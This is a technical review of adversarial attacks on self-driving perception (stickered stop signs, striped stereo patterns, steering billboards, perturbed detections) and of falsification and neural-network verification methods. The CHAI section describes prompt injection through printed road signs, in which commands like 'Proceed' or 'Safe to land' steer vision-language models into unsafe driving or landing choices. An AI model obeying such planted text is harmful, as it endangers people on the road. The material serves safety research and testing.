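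They then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera behind the windscreen. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. Lu and colleagues concluded that a simple majority vote over successive frames would protect the car.

However, they had optimised each pattern for one fixed image. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary digital attacks work poorly when printed, which is the problem that averaging over views addresses. Their results also include an exception: one of the coarser patterns, made against a sign classifier, did more damage from further away. At that distance the detection rate was 7%, compared with 30% for clean signs.

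A few months later the same group replied to the sticker study in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos of the stickered signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

They attributed this to cropping. Cutting an image tightly around the sign and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the stickers were tested under easier conditions than it seemed. A detector draws its own box around the sign, never quite accurately, so the pattern's position within the box varies slightly each time. The sticker study's classifiers also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, where fewer pixels need to change.

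Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune. That stopped being true within about two months. In December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that their own patterns defeated both detectors, some of them on physical objects, though the changes had to be large.

The group behind the stickers had also extended its method to object detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), YOLO missed a stop sign bearing two rectangular stickers in 210 of 247 frames indoors (85%) and in 146 of 230 outdoors (63.5%). A shorter report on that work, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), adds that in one video YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake.

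Printed patterns can therefore fool a detector, but the point about successive frames still applied, because YOLO recognised the stickered sign in the other 36.5% of outdoor frames.

### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues reported the first larger test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States.

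They reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. The cars' software was a black box, so they designed each pattern against two public detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars. They drove each car towards the sign at 5 miles per hour on an empty rooftop car park in sunshine, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

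Two cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25-mile-per-hour signs, making five pairs of car and sign. Three attacks and two public detectors brought the total to 30 combinations. Only two (6.67%) worked, whereas the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. Both successes were against stop sign recognition in the same car, and both worked in all three runs. One used the Eykholt attack, which had an original transfer rate of only 18.9%.

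The result is reassuring about cheap attacks that do not target a particular car, but it does not show that the systems are safe in general. Someone who could study one car's software closely might do better. Wang and colleagues estimate that their tests represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four of them.

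### The car's memory of a sign

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view. They showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds, whereas ordinary tracking software drops an object after about three seconds.

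Memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because a single recognition is enough for the car. It also makes it easier to fake one. Divide the approach into m moments, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in moment i. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If an attack has a 50% chance of success at each of five moments, the attacker hides a sign in 3.1% of approaches and fakes a sign in 96.9%. The formulas assume that the moments are independent. In practice, a detector that misses a sign at one moment is more likely to miss it at the next, so the true figures are probably closer together.

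Wang and colleagues applied a version of the first formula to outdoor measurements, this time of white-box attacks on public detectors using printed signs. They averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and memorising times of up to one second.

| Attack (label in the study) | Average share of frames with the sign hidden, 0 to 30 metres | Estimated chance of hiding the sign from a system with memory |
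|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues (RP₂) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The Eykholt stickers hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, which makes the product of the success rates across distances small. The effect is the opposite for fake signs. The SIB method's estimated success rate is 87.6% for faking a sign, about twice its rate for hiding one.

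The only car without such a memory resisted all six attacks on it, and both successful attacks were against a car that had one. This weakens the case for memory as the main protection. Something else must explain at least part of the low success rate, perhaps the difference between the cars' networks and the public ones.

The estimate also counts an attack as a failure if the car recognises the stop sign at any time before passing it. A car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop, so one that first recognises the sign at 8 metres would display it correctly but still run past it. The SIB attack hid the sign in at least 99% of frames between 15 and 30 metres, though some of those misses might have happened with a clean sign too.

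### Signs with written instructions

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text. Because such a model can read, an attacker can try to influence it with written commands. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, placed signs with plain commands such as "Proceed" in the camera's view. An automated search tried different wordings and colours and kept those that changed the model's answer. The search treated the model as a black box, but the attack assumed knowledge of the instructions that the vehicle's designers had given the model.

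Their road test used DriveLM, a research system that asks the model a series of questions about six camera images and derives an action, such as braking or turning left. With GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action in 81.8% of cases. On street scenes not used in the search, the rate was 81.9%, compared with 2.1% without a sign. InternVL, a smaller model with public weights, gave the attacker's answer in 51.3% of the new scenes, but also did so in 33.1% of them without a sign.

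The Decoder's headline, *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, overstates this experiment. The researchers added the signs digitally to recorded street scenes, and no vehicle moved in response to the models' answers. Neither model had special training for driving.

They did use printed signs in a test with a small robot car, which should have stopped because another robot was in its way. Given photographs from the car's camera, GPT-4o's decision was to drive on in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the other robot and 92.5% when the sign was beside it, compared with 4.3% without a sign. The rates for InternVL were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4% without a sign. One of GPT-4o's answers included a warning that the car could hit something if it moved forward, followed by the conclusion, based on the sign, that going forward was safe.

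The only system that Burbano and colleagues tested in a complete closed loop was a simulated drone that had to choose a roof for an emergency landing. Without any added sign, the drone always chose the safer roof. When they put a sign reading "Safe to land" on the other roof, it landed there in 92% of runs.

In the same landing task, ordinary adversarial patches succeeded much less often than attacks using words. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded in 10% of cases, and one covering 64% succeeded in 40%. The comparison is rough because the patch tests used a different model, but it suggests that resisting meaningless patterns gives a model little protection against words.

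Burbano and colleagues argue that a car must judge whether a written instruction is appropriate in its situation. Filtering out all text would be a poor defence, because cars have to obey the signs held up by people directing traffic around roadworks.

### Stripes that confuse stereo cameras

Some vehicles measure distance with a stereo camera, which is a pair of cameras side by side. An object appears in slightly different places in the two images, and the closer it is, the larger the shift:

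distance = F × B / s

where F is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and s the shift in pixels. To find s, the software looks for the shift at which the two images match best. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeated patterns cause trouble. If a pattern repeats every p pixels, then shifts of s, s + p and s − p all match about equally well.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and two cameras 0.3 metres apart, a car 15 metres ahead shifts by 20 pixels between the two images. If its rear carries stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 10 and 30 pixels also fit, which would put the car at 30 or 10 metres. A reading of 30 metres could delay braking, and a reading of 10 metres could cause unnecessary braking.

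The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that a team led by Sara Rampazzi demonstrated the second error by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The following vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, in traditional matching algorithms and in neural networks. The announcement gives no success rates, and the team is due to present the full study in November 2026.

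It is less clear how easily a small pattern can do this. In a test in *DepthVanish*, simply repeating a pattern within a small patch had almost no effect, and the system estimated a true distance of 7 metres as 7.1. More elaborate designs may be necessary. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) uses a camouflage texture that covers an object and makes it blend into the background in the depth estimate. It reports missed obstacles and faulty paths in tests with a complete driving system.

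A striped fence can cause this type of stereo error without any attacker. The error doesn't depend on a particular network's weights, because the two images really do match in several positions. The Florida team therefore changed how the software chooses between matches and modified the neural networks, instead of only training them on more striped images.

### What a pixel budget leaves out

A budget of 0.03 allows a small, separate change to every pixel. This covers sensor noise, slight differences in exposure, and changes made by an attacker who has broken into the connection between the camera and the network. It also covers many patterns that nobody could create from the roadside, because they alter the sky or are too fine for a camera to pick up from a few metres away. A network can therefore fail on images within the budget without being easy to fool on the road.

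But almost every other attack in this section exceeds the per-pixel budget. A black sticker on a white letter might change the pixels it covers from 0.9 to 0.1, which is 27 times the budget, while the rest of the image stays the same. Printed commands and billboards that steer a simulated car also make large changes to part of the image. The car's own movement can do this too. If the edge of a white sign shifts by one pixel against dark trees, a pixel there may change by 0.8, so a proof about one frame may not cover the next.

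Raising the budget doesn't solve the problem. At 0.5, every pixel can reach mid-grey. A photograph of a stop sign and one of an empty road can then become the same grey image, and no network can classify both correctly.

Modelling a sticker requires a different set of permitted images, in which the covered pixels can take any value and the others stay fixed. This set is easy to define for one frame and one known sticker position. On the road, the sticker's place and size in the image change from frame to frame and its colours depend on the light, so a proof would have to cover all those variations together.

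Local robustness is the wrong requirement for written signs, because it demands that the output stay the same, and a car should stop when a road worker holds up a stop sign. In the *CHAI* experiments, the model could read the words on a sign correctly and still act on them when it should not have. Local robustness also does not rule out errors on unperturbed images, such as when a striped fence makes a stereo network's depth estimate wrong by several metres.

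## Searching a driving simulator for scenes and images that cause a crash

A simulated drive can include a striped fence, a stickered sign or low sun, no matter how many pixels these change, and it shows what the vehicle does next. Black-box falsification searches such drives for crashes. It needs a simulator that runs the whole closed loop, a set of adjustable conditions (such as the brightness or the starting distance of the car ahead), a score that falls as a run gets closer to failure, and an optimiser that picks new conditions to lower the score. The optimiser uses only the conditions and the scores, so it does not need access to the internals of the driving software.

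### Scoring a run

Suppose a car must always keep more than 2 metres from the vehicle ahead. Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time:

always (d(t) > 2)

Here d(t) is the distance in metres at time t. The logic also turns each rule into a number, called its robustness, which is unrelated to the local robustness of a network. For this rule, it is the smallest margin at any moment of the run:

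ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 2)

The following two runs have the same starting conditions, but in run B the perception network detects the vehicle ahead later.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in run A (metres) | 25 | 16 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 − 2 = 1.2 |
| Distance in run B (metres) | 25 | 16 | 8 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 − 2 = −0.9 |

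Run A obeys the rule and run B breaks it. A pass-or-fail score would rate run A the same as a run that stopped 15 metres short. The robustness score shows that run A was a near miss, so similar conditions are worth including in the optimiser's search. It also guarantees that any run whose distances differ from run A's by less than 1.2 metres at every moment obeys the rule too.

More complex rules combine scores in the same way. "Eventually" takes the largest value over time instead of the smallest, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "not" reverses the sign. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) gives an example of a perception rule that requires the system to classify another road user correctly within one second after that road user becomes visible to the lidar, a laser distance sensor.

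The score can mislead an optimiser when a rule mixes quantities with different scales. If a car must keep its distance and also stay within half a metre of the lane's centre, the lane margin is never more than 0.5, while the distance margin may be 20. The score is the smaller of the two, which is almost always the lane margin, so the distance doesn't affect the search until a collision is close. One remedy that Corso and colleagues describe is to score each quantity separately and let the algorithm choose which one to lower next.

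### Choosing the next run

Simulating random conditions is enough to find crashes if they are common. If only one run in 100,000 ends in a crash, a random search needs about 100,000 runs to find one, and an optimiser can reduce that number. Corso and colleagues sort the search methods into four families.

- Optimisation methods treat all the disturbances in a run as one list of numbers, run the list, and adjust it according to the score.
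- Path-planning methods use the states that earlier runs reached, and extend the runs that look promising. Many of them need a simulator that can restart from a stored state.
- Reinforcement learning trains an adversary that chooses each disturbance from the current state. Adaptive stress testing belongs to this family.
- Importance sampling estimates how often failures occur. It samples dangerous conditions more often than they arise on the road and corrects for this afterwards, so a crash under conditions sampled ten times too often counts as a tenth of a crash.

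An optimiser that only lowers the safety score may produce absurd conditions, such as a pedestrian who runs straight at the car. Corso and colleagues therefore give a two-stage objective for finding the most likely failure. The search lowers the safety score until it finds a crash, then looks for crashes whose disturbances are more probable.

### Dividing the search between the car and the classifier

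Camera images make the number of possible conditions enormous. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels. There are 256^1,800,000 possible images of this kind, a number with more than four million digits. The emergency-braking system in the study used radar for obstacles within 30 metres and an image classifier for those further away. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia searched the vehicle model and the classifier separately.

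They first replaced the classifier with two imaginary ones, one always right and one always wrong. With each, they simulated the car approaching a stationary vehicle from starting speeds of 0 to 40 miles per hour and distances of 0 to 60 metres. The classifier's errors make no difference to the outcome if the car crashes even with the perfect classifier, or stops even with the one that is always wrong. The remaining starting conditions, from which the car is safe with the first classifier but crashes with the second, form the region of uncertainty.

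Only images from that region need testing. Dreossi and colleagues described each image by the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the scene. They sampled 1,000 evenly spread combinations of these values to map where AlexNet failed to recognise the car. It tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, perhaps because few of its training photographs showed them there.

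Finally, they ran the complete system on the suspicious cases. When the car started at 27 miles per hour, 45 metres from another car in the middle of a dark scene, the score was −23.86, which means a crash. When they moved the other car to the right and changed nothing else, AlexNet recognised it and the score rose to 9.09. Some suspected failures were harmless, including one at 28 miles per hour and 50 metres, which scored 9.93. Another network, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, but the error made no difference because the system relies on radar at that range.

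The simulated controller may also have contributed to the crashes. A car can stop from 30 miles per hour in about 15 metres, so a radar with a range of 30 metres should have been enough at 27 miles per hour even without the camera's early warning. A better braking controller might have prevented the crash without any change to AlexNet.

In a second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues simulated a car that had to brake for cows. Its network was 95% accurate on validation images. They varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the image, this time without the two imaginary classifiers. Most of the misclassified images they then tried in the simulator led to a collision.

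They state that one cannot expect a proof of correctness for systems this complex. However, they point out that the same division could support such a proof if a verifier could prove the two simplified models safe where they appear safe and another method could cover the whole region of uncertainty.

### Changing the scene or the whole picture

Dreossi and colleagues first looked for still images that were misread, then simulated the drive. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) instead used a score for the whole drive to direct the search from the start. The search changed the settings of the scene, and the simulator rendered the images. Some settings are continuous, such as a speed, and others are choices from a list, such as the colour of another car.

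An optimiser can't move gradually from a red car to a blue one, so Tuncali and colleagues used covering arrays for settings chosen from a list. A covering array is a small set of tests that includes every combination of options for any two settings (or three, or more). Ten settings with four options each have 1,048,576 combinations, but a few dozen tests can cover all pairs. Studies of ordinary software suggest that testing combinations of two to four settings finds more than 90% of failures. Tuncali and colleagues do not assume that this holds for neural networks, and they recommend covering arrays as a supplement to other tests.

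They also changed the search to look for the score closest to zero instead of the lowest score. The score closest to zero belongs to a collision at very low speed. Such "glancing" cases lie on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, so a small improvement in perception or braking might have prevented them. The lowest score usually belongs to a high-speed collision that no driver could have avoided, for instance because another car swerved at the last moment.

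A simpler approach disturbs the whole camera image in a fixed way, without an optimiser. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, found 38 kinds of perturbation in the literature and kept 32 that were suitable for driving images. They set the highest of five intensities just below the point where they themselves could no longer understand the scene. They applied the perturbations to every frame while a steering network with Bojarski and colleagues' design drove ten roads in each of two simulators. Without perturbations, the car completed every road.

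| Perturbation of every frame | Roads completed, Udacity simulator | Roads completed, Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 86% | 98% |
| Simulated snow | 30% | 96% |
| Altered colour channels | 24% | 82% |
| Image shifted sideways or vertically | 20% | 64% |
| Changed contrast | 90% | 52% |
| Increased saturation | 68% | 46% |

The noise did little harm in either simulator, just as random noise had little effect on the classifiers in the first adversarial experiments. The results for snow and contrast depend so much on the simulator and the network trained in it that a ranking of perturbations from one system is unreliable for another.

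The failures were useful for training. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained the Udacity network further on perturbed drives and tested it on 15 other roads in simulated weather. The share of roads completed rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 42% to 78% in rain. It also rose from 64% to 78% in normal weather, so part of the gain probably came from the additional roads in the training data.

### One billboard for a whole drive

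When the pattern on a roadside billboard makes a car swerve, the camera's view changes, and the pattern has to keep working in the new view. DeepBillboard, an earlier method, computed the pattern from images recorded on an undisturbed drive. The further the billboard steered the car from its recorded path, the less those images matched what the camera saw.

Von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023), in *DeepManeuver*, recomputed the pattern after every simulated step. Call the pattern x̃, the network f, the frames so far x₁ to xₙ, and the steering that the car actually carried out in frame t uₜ. At step n, the method looks for the pattern that minimises

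L(f(xₙ + x̃), target) + the sum over t = 1 … n − 1 of L(f(xₜ + x̃), uₜ)

where L measures the difference between two steering values. The first term pulls the newest frame towards the steering the attacker wants. The second makes the revised pattern reproduce the steering of all the earlier frames. Without it, a pattern that works well in the last few frames might no longer steer the car to the place where it would see them. The search uses projected gradient descent, so it needs the network's weights and is not a black-box method, although the simulator is treated as one.

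The network again followed Bojarski's design. Von Stein and colleagues trained it on 82,193 images from the BeamNG driving simulator. They computed 50 billboards per method and setting and drove past each one ten times. The next table shows the share of runs in which the car crashed or left the road, for billboards of 10 by 10 coloured squares. For "Improved DeepBillboard", they added random noise and a second recorded drive to DeepBillboard.

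| Road and direction of the attack | DeepBillboard | Improved DeepBillboard | DeepManeuver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, to the left | 0.0% | 5.8% | 30.4% |
| Straight road, to the right | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Right-hand bend, to the left | 8.8% | 12.9% | 10.8% |
| Right-hand bend, to the right | 15.0% | 79.0% | 94.2% |
| Left-hand bend, to the left | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Left-hand bend, to the right | 8.2% | 8.0% | 31.2% |

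Across all six cases and three billboard resolutions, the average success rate was 46.9% for DeepManeuver and 26.1% for DeepBillboard. The improved version of DeepBillboard reached 38.3%, so more than half of the gain came from changes that do not involve recomputing the pattern during the drive. DeepManeuver also took longer to compute a billboard, up to 405 seconds in the first case, compared with 53 for DeepBillboard.

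The direction of the attack mattered more than the method. The training track had five right-hand bends and one left-hand bend, and von Stein and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to right turns, which made it easier to push to the right. They trained it with only enough data to drive one track reliably, and expect all three methods to do worse against a better network.

DeepManeuver can also steer a car through a series of points. The simulated car hit the billboard in nearly 100% of runs. It cut a corner as intended in 68.4% and changed lanes in just over half, where success meant passing within 1 metre of each chosen point. With a tolerance of 2 metres, the success rate for lane changes rose above 85%.

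### Crashes despite a high perception score

Most driving systems have a separate planner, which chooses the car's path from a list of detected objects. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, altered this list rather than the images. They could move or rotate a detected car slightly, or delete it from a frame. They searched for errors that cause a collision while keeping the perception score as high as possible. This score, a standard one for object detectors, combines the share of objects found with the accuracy of their detected position, direction and other properties. A perfect score is 1.

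The first stage hides one car for the whole run. If that leads to a collision, the search shortens the hidden period by repeated halving. For example, if hiding the car for all ten seconds of a run causes a crash, the search next hides it only from second 5 onwards, and if the crash still happens, from second 7.5. Seven such steps locate the start of the hidden period to within a tenth of a second, and the search finds the end in the same way. The second stage restores some of the hidden detections at random, adds small position and rotation errors, and keeps any change that raises the perception score without preventing the crash.

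Sadeghi and colleagues tested two planners in five traffic situations in the CARLA simulator and found collisions in all five. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the first stage produced a crash with 48 missed detections out of 378. The second stage produced one with a single missed detection out of 390 and position errors that averaged 6 centimetres, which gave a perception score of 0.98. Most of the attacks had higher perception scores than 99% of the results from a leading camera-and-lidar detector on recorded drives.

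Simple car-following was harder to attack. Even the best search needed 63 missed detections out of 473, and position errors averaging 55 centimetres, to cause a crash.

A high average detection score is therefore weak evidence of safety. It gives an error at a harmless moment the same weight as one just before a collision, and the search placed its errors when the cars were close together. When Sadeghi and colleagues added random changes to these errors, the share of runs that still crashed fell quickly, while the perception scores stayed high for longer. So each failure occupies a small region of the possible errors, and a detector may rarely produce one by chance. But nobody can yet calculate the total probability of these regions. The experiment also did not look for camera images that would make a detector commit these errors.

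### Working backwards from the runway's edge

Searches that simulate one drive after another repeat a lot of work, because different drives pass through similar states. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* avoids this for the taxiing aircraft. It divides the aircraft's sideways position, position along the runway and heading into 101 values each, which gives about 1.03 million states. For each state, a flight simulator renders one image, from which the network and controller produce one command.

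With every command known, the score of each state follows from the states around it. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 metres or more from the centreline, so its margin at 6 metres is 4. In simplified form,

score of a state = the smaller of its own margin and the score of the state that follows

If the aircraft at 6 metres moves next to a state with a score of −0.5, its own score is also −0.5, because it will leave the runway later. The score is the robustness score of "always stay within 10 metres", computed for all starting states at once. The states with a score of zero or less form the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the aircraft leaves the runway.

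The whole computation took about 6.5 hours. Simulating a separate run from every state, at 6 seconds each, would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. For an indoor robot with five state variables and 24 million states, the method took 6.5 days, compared with an estimated 11,000 days for separate simulations.

The map of unsafe states also made unusual failures easier to find. The unsafe region was oddly large near one point on the runway, and images from there showed that the network had mistaken a marking at the side for the centreline. A random search needed 145 simulations on average to find one such failure. When the researchers covered the marking with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft stayed on course. At night the marking was too dark to mislead the network, so the aircraft was safer there than in the morning. Further along the runway, however, the centreline was also too dark,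 and the aircraft went off the runway.

The method scales badly with the number of state variables. Including one other car would add at least two, its position and speed, and with 101 values each, these would turn the aircraft's million states into ten billion. The map also covers only one airport at one time of day, and it is approximate between grid points. It contains one unaltered image per state, so it does not show what an adversary could do by changing the pixels.

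### What a search leaves untested

An adversary who can change every pixel in every frame has far more options than any of these searches covers. The aircraft's pixel box has 2¹²⁸ corners for each frame, so twenty frames give 2²⁵⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁷⁰, combinations of corners. Corso and colleagues give this growth over time as one of the main reasons safety validation is hard.

The studies search only a limited range of conditions, which makes crashes within that range easier to find but misses any outside it. Dreossi and colleagues described an image with three numbers, which cannot represent a lorry or a wet road. DeepManeuver controls at most 225 squares on a billboard, and its gradient search can stop at a pattern that no small change improves, even if a very different one would work better.

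A search that finds no crash therefore proves little. Before their attacks, Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned their driving system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical perception errors per situation. A system that crashes in 1% of runs would pass such a test 37% of the time. Even 1,000 random runs without a crash show with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below about 0.3% for conditions drawn in the same way. An optimiser doesn't choose its runs at random, so they don't support even that figure. It may find no crash because the car is safe or because the optimiser got stuck.

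## How a verifier checks every perturbation of one image

A search runs the network on one image at a time, whereas a verifier uses the network's weights to calculate with a whole box of images at once. The verifier can therefore rule out failures among images nobody has tried. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made this approach known, using networks that did not use camera images. They came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft (the intruder).

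The system had relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Forty-five small networks, totaling under 3 megabytes, could replace it. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to either side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but inputs between the tested ones could still produce wrong advice.

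The table gives some of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | proved for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
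| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | timed out |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample | 11.1 hours |

These networks were about ten times as large as any of their kind verified before, but a single proof could take hours.

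### A question with a yes-or-no answer

Let X be the set of permitted inputs and Y the set of forbidden outputs. The verifier has to answer one question:

is there an x in X for which f(x) is in Y?

This is a satisfiability problem, which asks whether any values meet a list of conditions. Any values that do are a counterexample, and if there are none, the property holds for every input in X. For a steering network with a pixel budget, X is the box around one image, and Y contains every output that differs from the clean one by ε or more. Y has two parts, outputs that are too high and outputs that are too low, which the verifier can check separately.

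When X contains few enough images, a computer can try them all. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) did this in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* for changes such as rotation and brightness. Because pixels have whole-number values and positions, checking every rotation of a 299 by 299 image by up to 2° in either direction takes at most 95,496 tests. This method works on a black box of any size and amounts to a proof for that image and that kind of change. Pei, Cao and colleagues verified an average of 31.7% of the images they tested, on systems that included four steering networks.

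A pixel budget permits far too many images for this, even when the image has only the taxiing aircraft's 128 pixels.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider an image with only two pixels, p and q, and a network with two ReLUs:

a = max(0, p − q)

b = max(0, p + q − 0.5)

y = a + b

Suppose y is the vehicle's estimated distance to the right of the lane's centre, in metres. In the clean image, both pixels are 0.5, so a = 0, b = 0.5 and y = 0.5. The budget is 0.1, so each pixel can range from 0.4 to 0.6. The property to prove is that y stays below 0.75 for all pixel values in that range.

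The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which follows the lowest and highest possible values through the network. The difference p − q lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. It can have either sign, so this ReLU can be off or on, which makes it an unstable neuron. The sum p + q − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the other ReLU is always on and b is simply p + q − 0.5. The intervals are therefore

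a from 0 to 0.2, b from 0.3 to 0.7, and y from 0.3 to 0.9.

The upper limit of 0.9 is above 0.75, so the intervals prove nothing. They are too wide because interval arithmetic treats a and b as independent. No image gives both a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, since a reaches 0.2 only when p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, and b reaches 0.7 only when both pixels are 0.6.

Splitting the unstable neuron into its two cases solves the problem.

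- Off: p ≤ q, so a = 0 and y = p + q − 0.5. This is at most 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7.
- On: p ≥ q, so a = p − q and y = (p − q) + (p + q − 0.5) = 2p − 0.5. This is also at most 0.7.

Every permitted image belongs to at least one of the two cases, so y cannot reach 0.75. The proof covers all images in the box, including those with fractional pixel values that no image file could store.

For a budget δ, the highest output in both cases is 0.5 + 2δ, which reaches 0.75 when δ = 0.125. With a wider budget of 0.15, the image p = 0.65, q = 0.5 is a counterexample, because it gives a = 0.15, b = 0.65 and y = 0.8.

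### Simplex with repairs and splits

A verifier that split every ReLU in a network of 300 could have to check 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex is designed to avoid most of these splits. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. A ReLU is not linear, so Reluplex treats its input and output as separate variables whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function.

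In the example, the search looks for an image with y ≥ 0.75. It could proceed as follows for a budget of 0.1.

1. Start from the clean image, where y is only 0.5.
2. Satisfy the linear conditions by raising a to its limit of 0.2 and p to 0.55. Now b = 0.55 and y = 0.75, but a should be p − q = 0.05.
3. Repair the ReLU by lowering a to 0.05. Now y is only 0.60, so the linear conditions fail again.

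Such repairs could continue forever. Katz and colleagues therefore counted the repairs to each ReLU and, after five, split it into an off case and an on case. In the example, simplex then finds no solution in either case, which completes the proof.

With a budget of 0.15, the search can succeed without any split. Raising a to 0.25 gives y = 0.75, but the ReLU's input p − q is still zero. Changing p to 0.625 and q to 0.375 raises the input to 0.25, matching a, and leaves b at 0.5. All the conditions now hold, so this image is a counterexample.

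On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex often had to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs before tighter bounds settled the rest. For the property about a distant, slower intruder, it needed about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, or roughly 37,000 per network. With a limit of four hours per query, Reluplex solved all eight of a set of simpler queries, the slowest in 93 seconds. Two general-purpose satisfiability solvers solved none of them, and two others solved two each.

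*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) uses the same procedure in a framework for convolutional networks, which are common in image processing. A convolution applies the same small set of weights across an image. Ehlers (2017) points out in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* that a verifier can treat a convolution like any other weighted sum. The two-pixel calculation therefore also applies to these networks.

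### A switch for each unstable neuron

Another approach is to give the problem to a mixed-integer programming solver, a general tool for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each unstable neuron by a switch z that is 0 for off and 1 for on. If l and u are the lowest and highest possible values of the neuron's input v, its output a must satisfy

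a ≥ 0, a ≥ v, a ≤ u × z, and a ≤ v − l × (1 − z)

In the example, v = p − q, l = −0.2 and u = 0.2. The conditions force a = 0 when z = 0 and a = p − q when z = 1. The solver can then search for the highest y, which is 0.7 and occurs when z = 1 and p = 0.6.

The method's speed depends heavily on tight bounds l and u. In the example, calculating them for pixels between 0 and 1 instead of between 0.4 and 0.6 would make both ReLUs appear unstable, and the problem would need two switches instead of one. Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect on a handwritten-digit classifier trained for robustness. With bounds for the actual box, the solver explored 1.9 cases per image on average, and the check took 3.5 seconds. With bounds for the full pixel range, the solver explored about 650 cases, and the check took 58 seconds.

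This probably also explains two results that seem to conflict. In the comparison by Katz and colleagues, Gurobi, a commercial solver, answered only three of the eight queries and timed out whenever it had to split cases. A few months later, Tjeng and colleagues reported that their mixed-integer method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest harmful perturbation. Much of their improvement came from better bounds, although the networks and tasks also differed.

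### Straight lines around the bend

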